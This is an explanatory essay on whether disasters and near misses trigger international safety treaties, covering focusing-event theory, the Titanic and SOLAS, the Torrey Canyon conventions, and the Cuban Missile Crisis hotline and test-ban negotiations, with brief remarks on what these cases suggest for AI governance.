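# Crises and near misses as triggers of international safety agreements, and what they suggest for AI

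## What does it mean for a crisis to trigger an agreement?

In international safety agreements, states accept common rules to prevent accidents or limit the damage they cause. These agreements cover ships, nuclear reactors, weapons tests, chemicals and disease, and several of the best known came soon after a disaster or a narrow escape. The first convention on safety at sea followed the sinking of the Titanic in 1912. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link between their capitals and joined Britain in banning most nuclear tests. Exactly five months after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, states adopted two treaties in Vienna. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* obliges a state to report an accident whose radiation may cross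 a border, and the other treaty covers emergency assistance.

Other serious events had no such result. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and caused about $8 billion in damage. Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, finds that it led to minimal international governance. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people on the official count, and Chatham House finds that it produced little or nothing in the way of lasting international mechanisms, even though the World Health Assembly has since adopted a Pandemic Agreement.

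Some analysts now expect a crisis to produce the international AI rules that diplomacy has not. Chatham House, for example, judges that progress on binding rules has stalled and that a significant disruption will probably have to come first. Whether older cases support that expectation depends on what it means for a crisis to "trigger" an agreement, which can be anything from being its sole cause to providing a convenient occasion for it.

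### Focusing events, near misses and warning shots

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984, in a book on why the US government takes up some problems and ignores others. He used it loosely, for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, narrowed the term to something researchers can measure. Under his definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes in full, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

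The condition that officials and the public learn of an event at the same time separates a shock from a slowly worsening statistic. When officials know of a problem long before voters do, specialists can handle it at their own pace. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) describes how a sudden public event can move the issue from specialists into high politics.

The definition also includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. Birkland therefore classifies events by their features and then looks for effects, usually over the following two years. Scholars can still disagree about whether an event qualifies. DeLeo and Taylor's team argue that COVID-19 does not, because experts had expected a pandemic, and this one had no single location and unfolded over months. The abstract of *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative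 Numbing* calls the pandemic a prime example. The stricter reading is more useful here, because a category that includes every large misfortune cannot help explain why some lead to treaties.

A near miss is an event that could have caused great harm but did not, through luck or late intervention. ASTM (2023), a technical standards body, defines it more formally as a sequence of events that could have ended in a loss and did not, only because of a "fortuitous or intentional break" in the chain. Birkland's definition of a focusing event can include near misses, because possible future harm is enough. But a near miss becomes a focusing event only if people hear about it. The Cuban Missile Crisis was both, because no nuclear war followed and the world watched it in real time. If officers keep a false alarm at a missile warning station classified for twenty years, it is a near miss but not a focusing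 event.

"Warning shot" comes from debates about AI, where it means an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions the common expectation that a limited disaster would serve as a "Chernobyl moment" and bring about global cooperation. In its game-theoretic model of a race to build general AI, a warning shot changes little unless it also changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by prompting regulators to impose liability.

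An event becomes a warning shot through the inference people draw from it, and they may draw the wrong one or none. A 2026 essay, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, lists conditions for an effective one. Some resemble Birkland's, in that the event should be sudden and make a strong impression. The essay adds that people must perceive AI as the cause, whether or not it was, and that the event must turn them against further AI development instead of persuading them to buy more AI for defence. This is a demanding standard because the essay favours an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI. A government that wanted only an incident-reporting treaty could succeed with much less public hostility to AI. It would still need attribution, meaning that the states concerned are satisfied about what and who caused the event. Public suspicion may be enough to start a debate, but a state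 that disputes the cause has a ready reason not to sign.

### Three streams and a window

Kingdon's book also supplied the most widely used account of how attention turns into policy. It built on the "garbage can" model, an earlier theory of organisations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers drift separately and meet partly by chance. Kingdon sorted these elements into three streams, which *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes.

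The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think government should fix. Conditions enter it through statistics, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that importance alone does not get a condition into the stream. The same facts can also be used to define quite different problems. Their example is tobacco, which over five decades has been treated as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a risk that adults may freely take, and part of a public health epidemic.

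In the policy stream, officials, academics and campaigners work out proposals, often for years and with no immediate prospect of success. The proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and consistent with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of leadership, the demands of organised interests and the public mood as politicians perceive it.

Most of the time the three streams run separately. A policy window is the short period in which they can be joined, making a politically impossible change possible. Joining them takes what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, people who spend time, energy and money pushing a favoured proposal and, when the window opens, present it as the answer to the problem that has suddenly drawn attention.

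The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 shows this sequence. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill law for years, so proposals were already available. The spill fouled a stretch of Alaskan coast that Americans thought of as pristine, and television showed the damage nationwide almost immediately. This made the problem undeniable and inaction politically riskier, and in 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. Birkland suspects that the same spill twenty years earlier, without live pictures, might have had less influence.

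Policy windows close quickly. The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a campaigners' guide that summarises Kingdon, gives several reasons: the problem seems to be fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves office, or no single alternative emerges. The last reason explains why timing favours people who already have a draft text. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) argues that by the time attention suddenly turns to a problem, it is too late to start devising a solution. Opponents can also take advantage of the short window by slowing the proceedings until alarm fades and the costs of action become clear, or by crowding the debate with rival accounts of what went wrong. DeLeo, Taylor and their co-authors cite American school shootings, which repeatedly capture the agenda but seldom change the law.

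Later scholars split the window in two. In a version that Signé credits to Herweg and colleagues, an agenda window joins a problem to a proposal, and a separate decision window determines whether anyone adopts it. Vetoes and the number of seats each party holds matter far more in the decision window. Øvald further revises this, arguing that the agenda window often produces only a commitment to act, with its content still to be negotiated. In the familiar international equivalent, leaders meet after a shock, issue a communiqué promising new rules, and leave negotiators to write them after media attention has faded.

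Kingdon built the model from interviews about American health and transport policy, so applying it to treaties needs some care. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, treat its application to international and supranational bodies, above all the European Union, as a recent extension. Each government negotiating a treaty has its own politics stream, so a window may be open in Stockholm and shut in Moscow. Countries may also learn different things from the same event. Birkland notes that the 2011 Fukushima accident reopened arguments about nuclear power in Japan, Europe and the United States, and that countries came to different conclusions.

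### From signature to law

Treaties also become law more slowly than headlines suggest. Negotiators first adopt a text, fixing its form and content. States then sign it, but for most important treaties signing is not the decisive act. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, when a treaty is subject to ratification, signing expresses a state's willingness to continue the process but does not bind it to the treaty's duties. Signing does create one obligation, to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

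Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The gap between signing and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home, often from a legislature, and to pass whatever laws the treaty requires. A state that missed the signing period can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

Even a ratified treaty may not yet be in force. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets each treaty set the date and manner of its entry into force. If a treaty doesn't specify these and the negotiating states make no other agreement, it enters into force only once all of them have consented to be bound. Drafters therefore usually set a threshold, such as a number of ratifications, and a low threshold can bring a treaty into force years sooner. The Early Notification Convention took effect on 27 October 1986,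 31 days after its adoption. States concluded the Vienna Convention itself in 1969, but it entered into force only in January 1980. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists a 1986 companion convention on treaties with international organisations as still not in force.

States can shorten the wait in two ways. They can agree to provisional application, which means applying all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. Or they can conclude a framework convention, a general treaty that sets out broad aims and leaves specific duties to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a protocol to a framework convention of 1985.

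A crisis may push governments to sign an agreement within a few months, but countries ratify it one by one afterwards, under ordinary political conditions. Whether an agreement counts as a quick success or a failure can therefore depend on whether it is judged by the date it was signed or the date it entered into force.

### A test for cause

A crisis can precede an agreement without causing it. Birkland concludes that focusing events can break deadlocks or accelerate trends already under way, but do not create new policies by themselves. To tell these possibilities apart in a particular case, a historian needs to answer four questions.

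1. What had anyone proposed or drafted before the event?
2. What changed afterwards?
3. How long did each step take?
4. What else could explain the result?

The most direct evidence of a shock's role is what drafts existed before it. If governments had for years refused to sign a nearly finished text, the shock probably made them willing to sign but added little to the content. If negotiators were already close to agreement, the shock may have only made the treaty arrive sooner. If a detailed treaty appeared soon after the shock and nothing existed beforehand, the shock deserves more of the credit, but such cases should be treated with suspicion because there was usually an earlier draft.

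A crisis leads to real change when states' duties or conduct change, and a new document is weak evidence of either. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues warn that much legislation passed after disasters merely sends more money to existing institutions. A treaty can likewise simply record what states were already doing. A more useful test compares what a government could lawfully do or withhold the day before the event with what it could do or withhold once the treaty bound it.

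Dates help to test whether a crisis triggered an agreement. If the crisis worked through public alarm, its effect should appear while the alarm lasted. If talks stalled for three years and revived under a new president, the new president is the better explanation. Separate dates for adoption, signature, ratification and entry into force also show where an agreement slowed down.

Ruling out other explanations is the hardest part of showing that a crisis triggered an agreement. A new leader, better relations between rivals, a cheaper technology or a shift in an industry's position may come around the same time as the disaster. No one can observe what would have happened in 1986 without Chernobyl, for example. The best available evidence is the record of what negotiators wanted before the event, and whether similar events led to agreements when those other conditions were missing.

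### The shocks that led to nothing

Looking only at successes makes that comparison impossible. Lists of famous safety treaties and their disasters show how many treaties followed a shock. A government wondering whether the next crisis will produce a treaty needs to know how many shocks led to one, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight of ten safety treaties, or 80 per cent, followed a disaster. Disasters then look like the normal route to agreement. But if 200 disasters of similar gravity occurred over the same period, only 4 per cent of them led to a treaty. Even that might be a strong effect if treaties almost never appear in years without a disaster, so the count should include those years too.

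The bias is worse because crises that led to agreements are better remembered. A disaster that produced a convention is mentioned in the convention's preamble, in anniversary speeches and in textbooks, while one that produced only two conferences and a lapsed draft is recorded in archives. Near misses are the least likely to be remembered, because the officials who know about them often have reasons to keep quiet, and no one knows how many have stayed secret.

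The reasoning here can also become circular. If an event is called a "focusing event" only after policy has changed, then focusing events always change policy by definition. Selecting cases by their features before looking at the outcome avoids this. Birkland's *After Disaster* does this for earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and examines failures along with successes.

Looking at each disaster separately can still mislead when counting failures. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues review research suggesting that policy windows tend to open through experience accumulated over several events rather than after a single one. A disaster that led to no treaty may have produced a draft, an institution or a group of experts that proved useful after a later disaster. In that case, Birkland's usual span of two years is too short to conclude that the first disaster had no effect.

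## What did the Titanic change in the law of safety at sea?

The Titanic struck an iceberg late on 14 April 1912 and sank within three hours, killing about 1,500 of the 2,200 people on board. Twenty-one months later, the main shipping nations signed the first convention on the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency now responsible for the convention, attributes it to the sinking. In UN News' *On centenary of Titanic sinking, UN official urges fresh commitment* (2012), the IMO's then Secretary-General, Koji Sekimizu, traces both the treaty and the organisation's own roots to the disaster. The evidence that the disaster led to the treaty's rules is good for lifeboats and ice, but weaker for radio. The 1914 treaty never took effect as planned.

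### From the sinking to the London conference

The Titanic complied with British lifeboat rules. *Board of Trade's Administration*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, reports that the law required lifeboat places for 962 people, and that the ship had places for 1,178 but carried 2,201.

A US Senate subcommittee opened hearings four days after the sinking and reported on 28 May. The British inquiry, under the judge Lord Mersey, began on 2 May and reported on 30 July. Khan (2017), in *The International Ice Patrol*, attributes this speed to public pressure. He adds that neither inquiry could establish legal negligence by the builders, the owners or the crew, so attention turned to the law itself.

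Both inquiries recommended lifeboats for everyone, crews trained to handle them, radio operators on duty day and night, and hulls better divided into watertight compartments. The United States accepted the safety certificates of countries whose inspection laws resembled its own, but the United States Senate Inquiry's *Recommendations* proposed ending this unless foreign governments soon revised their laws. European lines depended on New York, so they might have to meet one set of rules at home and another there, a problem that a common treaty would remove.

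The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry called for an international conference, "unless already done", in the last of its 24 *Recommendations*. By then Germany had proposed negotiations, as the British prime minister confirmed on 13 May (Hansard, 1912), and the US Congress had produced its own resolution in June. The conference opened in London on 12 November 1913, with Mersey presiding. Thirteen states, with Australia, Canada and New Zealand represented separately, signed the convention on 20 January 1914.

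### What the convention required

The convention based the number of lifeboats on the number of people aboard, rather than on the ship's tonnage as British rules had done. Marine Review (1914) summarised the principle as meaning that a ship could never, at any point in its voyage, carry more people than its lifeboats and pontoon rafts could hold. The Spectator (1914) reported that the boats alone had to hold at least three-quarters of the people aboard. On the Titanic, officers had sent several boats away partly empty. The convention required the davits, the cranes that lower the boats, to be strong enough to lower a full boat while the ship leaned 15 degrees.

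The convention's radio rules addressed a different failure, a missed distress call. Howeth (1963) estimates in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that the nearest ship, the Californian, was no more than 20 miles away. Its only operator had shut down his set after 16 hours on duty. The convention required radio on merchant ships that carried 50 or more people on the international voyages it covered. Ships with 200 or more people on board and a speed of 13 knots had to keep a continuous radio watch, as did transatlantic ships with more than 50 people.

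The convention set up an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. The United States would manage it, and the states that used the route would share the cost. Britain's share was 30 per cent, and France, Germany and the United States were to pay 15 per cent each. A captain who was warned of ice near his course had to slow down at night or steer clear. The delegates would not prescribe routes. Khan explains that freedom of the seas and a captain's right to choose his course were still too strong, so shipping companies only had to publish the routes they intended to use.

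The convention's most technical rules covered ship construction. The Titanic had a double bottom but no double hull, and some of its watertight walls, or bulkheads, stopped well short of the top of the hull. Marine Review's *Safety at Sea* (1914) describes how the convention limited the size of compartments. Designers had to calculate the "floodable length" at each point of the ship. This was the longest section of hull, centred on that point, that could flood without the ship sinking past a line three inches below the deck where the bulkheads ended. They had to assume that water could fill 80 per cent of a steamship's machinery space, 60 per cent of its cargo space and 95 per cent of its passenger quarters. The longest passenger ships had to meet the strictest standard. These rules applied in full only to ships begun after 1 July 1915. For older ships, governments had to consider any practicable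 and reasonable improvements.

Inspectors were to survey each ship before it entered service and every year afterwards, and a ship that complied received a certificate valid in all the member states.

### What existed before April 1912

Few of these ideas were new. In 1886 a committee of British officials urged that emigrant ships carry enough life-saving gear for everyone on board, and a year later a parliamentary committee said much the same of all seagoing passenger ships. The Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated shipping, issued a table of minimum lifeboats in 1894, but its top category was "10,000 tons and upwards", and the Titanic measured 46,328 tons.

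Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board of Trade's nautical adviser until 1911, told the British inquiry why the Board had not extended its lifeboat table. He said that Atlantic travel had an excellent safety record, ships were getting stronger, radio was spreading, and owners were already carrying more boats than the law required. He thought a government department should not impose rules on a trade with a clean record. The inquiry thought these arguments had force but did not justify the delay.

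The Board had begun a revision in February 1911, after questions in Parliament, so we can compare what British officials were considering before the disaster with what states agreed after it. The table below gives the minimum number of lifeboat or raft places for a ship of the Titanic's size, counting ten cubic feet per person, as the inquiry did. The second column applies if officials judged the ship's watertight compartments efficient. The advisory committee's lower figure also assumed that the ship had radio.

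| Rule or proposal | Ordinary minimum | Minimum with efficient compartments |
|---|---|---|
| British rules of 1894 | 962 | 756 |
| Draft by the Board's chief ship surveyor, February 1911 | 2,493 | 1,750 |
| Advisory committee's proposal, July 1911 | 1,452 | 830 |
| SOLAS, January 1914 | Everyone on board | Everyone on board |

The advisory committee's proposal had gone furthest, and under it the Titanic could lawfully have sailed with fewer boats than it carried. The Board replied to the committee on 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee* prints the letter, which called for a "very careful and thorough revision" of the table. Mersey was satisfied that officials had ordered the letter some days before the disaster. Reform was therefore already coming, but officials were still considering letting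 ships carry even fewer lifeboats if they were well divided into watertight compartments. The chief surveyor, who had favoured this, told the inquiry after the sinking that he had changed his mind. This is strong evidence that the Titanic changed the content of the lifeboat rule as well as its date.

Shipping companies acted before any treaty required them to. Khan writes that within weeks of the sinking, every major North Atlantic line was advertising lifeboats for everyone on board. The convention added a duty to provide them, which would remain after the publicity faded and would also cover lines that had made no such promise.

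A convention signed in Berlin in 1906, six years before the Titanic sank, regulated ship-to-shore radio and gave distress calls priority. The US Senate declined to ratify it in 1908, when the radio companies opposed it. Two accidents then changed American opinion. In January 1909 another ship rammed the liner Republic off Nantucket, and the Republic's radio call brought ships that took about 1,650 people off the two damaged vessels. The next year Congress required radio and one operator on most ocean-going ships with 50 or more passengers. In November 1911 the Prinz Joachim hit a reef in the Bahamas, and no ship answered its first calls. Many ships had a single operator, who was normally asleep at that hour. The politician William Jennings Bryan, one of the stranded passengers, pressed Congress to strengthen the law.

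The Senate reopened the Berlin convention in February 1912 because other members had withdrawn the American invitation to the next radio conference after the United States failed to ratify. Howeth, a naval historian, rejects the common claim that the Titanic was the compelling reason for the US radio licensing law of 1912, because a Senate subcommittee had finished work on the bill before the ship sailed. He credits the disaster with ensuring that the bill passed and with the quick adoption of a second law requiring two radio operators.

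That radio conference, arranged the year before, opened in London seven weeks after the sinking. The delegates added requirements for continuous radio watches on certain ships and six hours of emergency power to the treaty they signed on 5 July. But they considered that they had no authority to make ships carry radio, so they asked governments to agree on a common law requiring it, which governments did in SOLAS eighteen months later.

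The delegates of 1913 had an existing treaty to build on only for radio. On other subjects they had national rules, inquiry reports and a voluntary 1898 agreement under which five steamship companies kept to fixed Atlantic lanes. The ice patrol began as an improvisation after the sinking, when the US Navy sent two cruisers to the Grand Banks.

The main obstacle to a general treaty had been political. Khan describes decades of futile negotiation, in which Britain preferred to write its own rules and invite other countries to adopt them. He also says the rise of other maritime powers had made this practice untenable by the late 1800s, so some agreement might have come without the Titanic. There is much less reason to think it would have come by January 1914, or that it would have required a place in a boat or raft for everyone on board.

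### Why the treaty did not take effect

States had until 31 December 1914 to ratify the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which was due to enter into force on 1 July 1915, but by then most of the signatories were at war. Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden met the deadline, although The Spectator had told its readers that ratification was assured. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* shows that Britain reserved the right to postpone enforcing parts of the convention until the fighting ended.

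It is slightly unclear whether the treaty was ever law. UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* lists it as in force from 1 July 1915. Khan notes that its wording should have bound the five states, but finds that nobody treated it as binding. Those five would have covered only 39 per cent of the cost of the ice patrol.

The war does not explain every failure to ratify. The United States was neutral, and its Senate consented in December 1914, subject to a reservation about the country's right to end certain treaties, but the United States did not complete ratification.

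Khan finds that shipowners followed most of the convention's rules voluntarily and that Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries passed laws applying them. The Americans ran the ice patrol in 1915 and 1916, stopped after entering the war and resumed in 1919. Khan reports no loss of life or property to an iceberg under the patrol's watch since 1913, although radar and stronger hulls must also have helped in the later decades.

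### The Eastland

Khan considers the US Seamen's Act of March 1915 the most important of those national laws. About two-thirds of its text dealt with life-saving equipment and the manning of lifeboats. In 1915 the owners of the Eastland, an excursion steamer, added three lifeboats and six rafts to the ship. Three weeks later, on 24 July, it rolled over beside its dock in the Chicago River with about 2,500 people on board, killing 844 of them.

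George Hilton, an American transport historian, argued in his 1995 book *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* that the demand for "boats for all" helped to sink the Eastland. The new equipment weighed many tons and sat on the top deck, where extra weight most raises a ship's centre of gravity and weakens its ability to right itself. No one tested the ship's stability afterwards. The manager of a Great Lakes steamer line had warned Congress in 1914 that some shallow lake vessels would capsize if they had to carry so many boats.

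There are good reasons not to blame the lifeboats alone. The Eastland had leaned alarmingly several times since its launch in 1903, and its ballast tanks were slow and awkward to fill. The owners had recently laid concrete on some of its floors, and the ship was loaded to its licensed limit that morning. In 1935 a federal appeals court blamed the engineer for mismanaging the ballast. The owners had also added the extra boats before the lifeboat provisions of the Seamen's Act took effect, and the boats helped them qualify to carry more passengers.

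Hilton's argument is persuasive in the limited sense that the lifeboats probably removed some of the little stability the ship had. The more serious mistake was to add weight high up without a stability test. The London delegates had written their rules for ships on international voyages, but the movement they encouraged extended the lifeboat requirement to lake steamers of a very different design. The safety rule created a new hazard on ships where nobody had checked how it would work.

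### Later versions and tacit acceptance

Governments met again in London in April 1929 to revise the 1914 text. *Message to the Senate Transmitting a Convention for the Promotion of Safety* (Hoover, 1929) lists 18 countries as signatories. The new version came into force in 1933, so the international duty to provide lifeboat places became generally binding law nearly 21 years after the sinking, although delegates had settled its main terms by 1914. The United States ratified only in 1936, after a fire on the liner Morro Castle had killed more than 130 people off New Jersey.

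A third version of the convention followed in 1948 and a fourth in 1960. Each was a complete new treaty that states had to ratify. The 1960 convention was the first major task of the IMO, which states had agreed to create in 1948 and which began work in 1959 under an earlier name. UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention* explains that the plan was to keep the 1960 text current through regular amendments. But an amendment needed the express acceptance of two-thirds of the parties, and governments with no objection often failed to reply. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 came into force.

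The 1974 version, which is still in use, began treating silence as consent. Under this procedure, which IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* calls tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless an agreed number of parties object before then. An amendment to most technical rules fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects in time is not bound by the change. Amendments to the treaty's main articles and general provisions still need express acceptance.

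The gain in speed is large. When the cruise ship Costa Concordia capsized off Italy in January 2012, some passengers had not had a safety drill, because the rules allowed up to 24 hours after boarding to hold one. An amendment requiring a drill before or immediately after departure became binding in January 2015. That took three years, compared with 21 for the lifeboat rules that followed the Titanic, but it was also a far smaller change, made to a treaty that nearly every shipping nation had already joined.

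### The Torrey Canyon

The IMO's value is harder to measure after a disaster that existing treaties did not cover. On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran onto rocks between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly with about 119,000 tons of crude oil. It was registered in Liberia and lay outside British waters. The British government eventually bombed the wreck from the air to burn the oil, but it was unclear whether a coastal state could legally do this to a foreign ship on the high seas, or who would pay for the damage.

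The organisation's council met in special session in early May, less than seven weeks after the wreck, whereas delegates first met 19 months after the Titanic sank. The council set up a legal committee, and the Comité Maritime International, a private association of maritime lawyers founded in 1897, drafted a convention on liability. In November 1969 a conference in Brussels adopted two conventions. One allowed coastal states to act on the high seas against a grave and imminent threat of oil pollution. The other made shipowners liable for oil damage without proof of fault, up to a limit, and required larger tankers to carry insurance.

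The treaties were adopted 32 months after the wreck, 11 months longer than the process took in 1912–14. A standing body allowed work to start sooner, but the whole process still took longer, probably because the liability convention moved large costs between shipowners, insurers, oil companies and governments, while much of SOLAS set standards that the leading lines had already begun to meet. Tacit acceptance did not speed up the process either, because these were new treaties that needed ratification. Both entered into force in 1975, eight years after the spill.

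## How far did the Cuban Missile Crisis cause the hotline and the 1963 test ban?

Unlike the wrecks of the Titanic and the Torrey Canyon, the Cuban Missile Crisis did very little visible damage, and people remember it for the nuclear war it nearly caused. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October and ordered a naval blockade to keep further weapons off the island. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

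The crews of American destroyers used practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The outside world learned of the torpedo only decades later, so this danger cannot have influenced the diplomacy of 1963, though the public confrontation could have.

The crisis was the main reason for the hotline between Washington and Moscow. It contributed less to the test ban, because the United States and Britain had proposed most of the treaty's text eight weeks before the world heard about the missiles.

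### The hotline

During the crisis the two leaders had no quick way to reach each other. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took nearly twelve hours to arrive in full at the State Department. On 28 October Moscow radio broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles, which was faster than sending it through an embassy. The Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a commercial telegraph company. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that his staff could only pray that the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office without stopping to chat with a girl.

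According to PNND, a network of legislators who favour nuclear disarmament, drafts of a direct-line system had existed since 1954 and the crisis gave the final push. In April 1963 the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate on an American proposal for the line. Bechhoefer (1973), in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect*, treats this as a hint that Moscow wanted better relations generally. Negotiators signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day.

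The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), a copy of which is kept by the Federation of American Scientists, imposed light duties. Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link carried text, not speech, despite its nickname, the "red phone". The main telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace organisation, adds that a radio circuit through Tangier served as a back-up.

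The case that the crisis caused the hotline is strong. The hotline addressed a problem both leaders had just experienced, and they agreed to it in writing within eight months, after earlier proposals had produced nothing for more than eight years. It also didn't require either side to give up weapons, admit inspectors or win a legislative vote. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward", which seems fair.

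The two governments kept improving the hotline, and in 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits. Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) describes the later addition of facsimile machines, which could send maps and drawings as well as text. Leaders used the link during the Six Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ruhl, who recommends a similar channel between the United States and China for AI incidents, concedes that the hotline's value is hard to measure, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without it.

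### Fallout and the first talks

The campaign for a test ban began more than eight years before the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The testers had expected a yield of 8 megatons but got 15, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, includes a military analysis that found hazardous contamination over some 5,000 square miles. Radioactive debris, or fallout, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died.

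The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that atmospheric tests harmed health, although its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. A government study tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. President Eisenhower saw the political damage early, complaining to his advisers in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But his officials disagreed about a ban, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The Bravo test was a focusing event by any definition, but a researcher who looked only at the two years after it would have found no agreement.

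On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished an intensive series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how this put the United States in a difficult position, since it was about to begin its own series. Eisenhower dismissed the Soviet move as a "gimmick" and repeated an old suggestion that experts should first study how to detect violations. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought Khrushchev was extremely unlikely to agree, but Khrushchev did, to the surprise of most American officials.

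The experts met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that about 170 monitoring stations could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. This encouraged the three nuclear powers to open treaty negotiations on 31 October 1958, and they soon stopped testing under an informal moratorium.

### The dispute over inspectors

Seismic stations could record an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from a small earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first proposed an international staff of roughly 10,000 for the monitoring stations, more than twice the size of the United Nations Secretariat's staff at the time. Soviet negotiators wanted the host country to staff each station, with one or two foreign observers, and demanded what amounted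 to a veto over inspections.

A scientific error made matters worse. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data from underground tests showed the experts had been too optimistic. The Air Force office behind the reassessment had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet negotiators were right to challenge the figures, but the work was so secret that American scientists took several years to find the mistake.

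Even so, by May 1960 the two sides had a workable outline. They would ban all tests except small underground ones, and would suspend those while scientists improved detection. They still had to settle how long the suspension would last and how many inspections to allow. Senator Hubert Humphrey, a leading supporter of a ban, thought 20 to 30 inspections a year were needed on Soviet territory. Richard Latter, of the RAND Corporation, calculated that 16 might be enough, or eight if there were monitoring stations throughout the world. Soviet delegates had spoken privately of two or three. Then, on 1 May, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union, and hopes of settling these points at a summit in Paris disappeared.

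The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed with underground tests that month and atmospheric tests the next spring. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The two sides kept bargaining over the number of inspections. In the early 1960s the Americans usually asked for 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet soil, and the Soviets usually offered three. The Soviets withdrew that offer in November 1961 and insisted that each country's own instruments were sufficient, but by the end of 1962 Khrushchev was again suggesting two or three. The Americans came down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how an inspection would work.

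A treaty could fail over two or three inspections a year because both governments cared about more than telling earthquakes from secret tests. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. In 1960 a senior Pentagon official, James Douglas, argued that opening up the Soviet Union would be worth more than any gain from further tests. Khrushchev suspected this motive, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Kennedy also needed the Senate to approve the treaty. At hearings in 1960 several members of Congress had concluded that an inspection had almost no chance of finding evidence of a secret test, so a quota small enough for Moscow was unlikely to satisfy senators.

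### The draft of August 1962

Long before the missile crisis, American officials had thought of avoiding the dispute over inspection with a ban that left out underground tests. John McCone, who led the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed one inside the government in January 1959, and Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a version that April. In September 1961, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an immediate ban on atmospheric tests that produced fallout, with no international inspection. The Soviet Union refused both offers.

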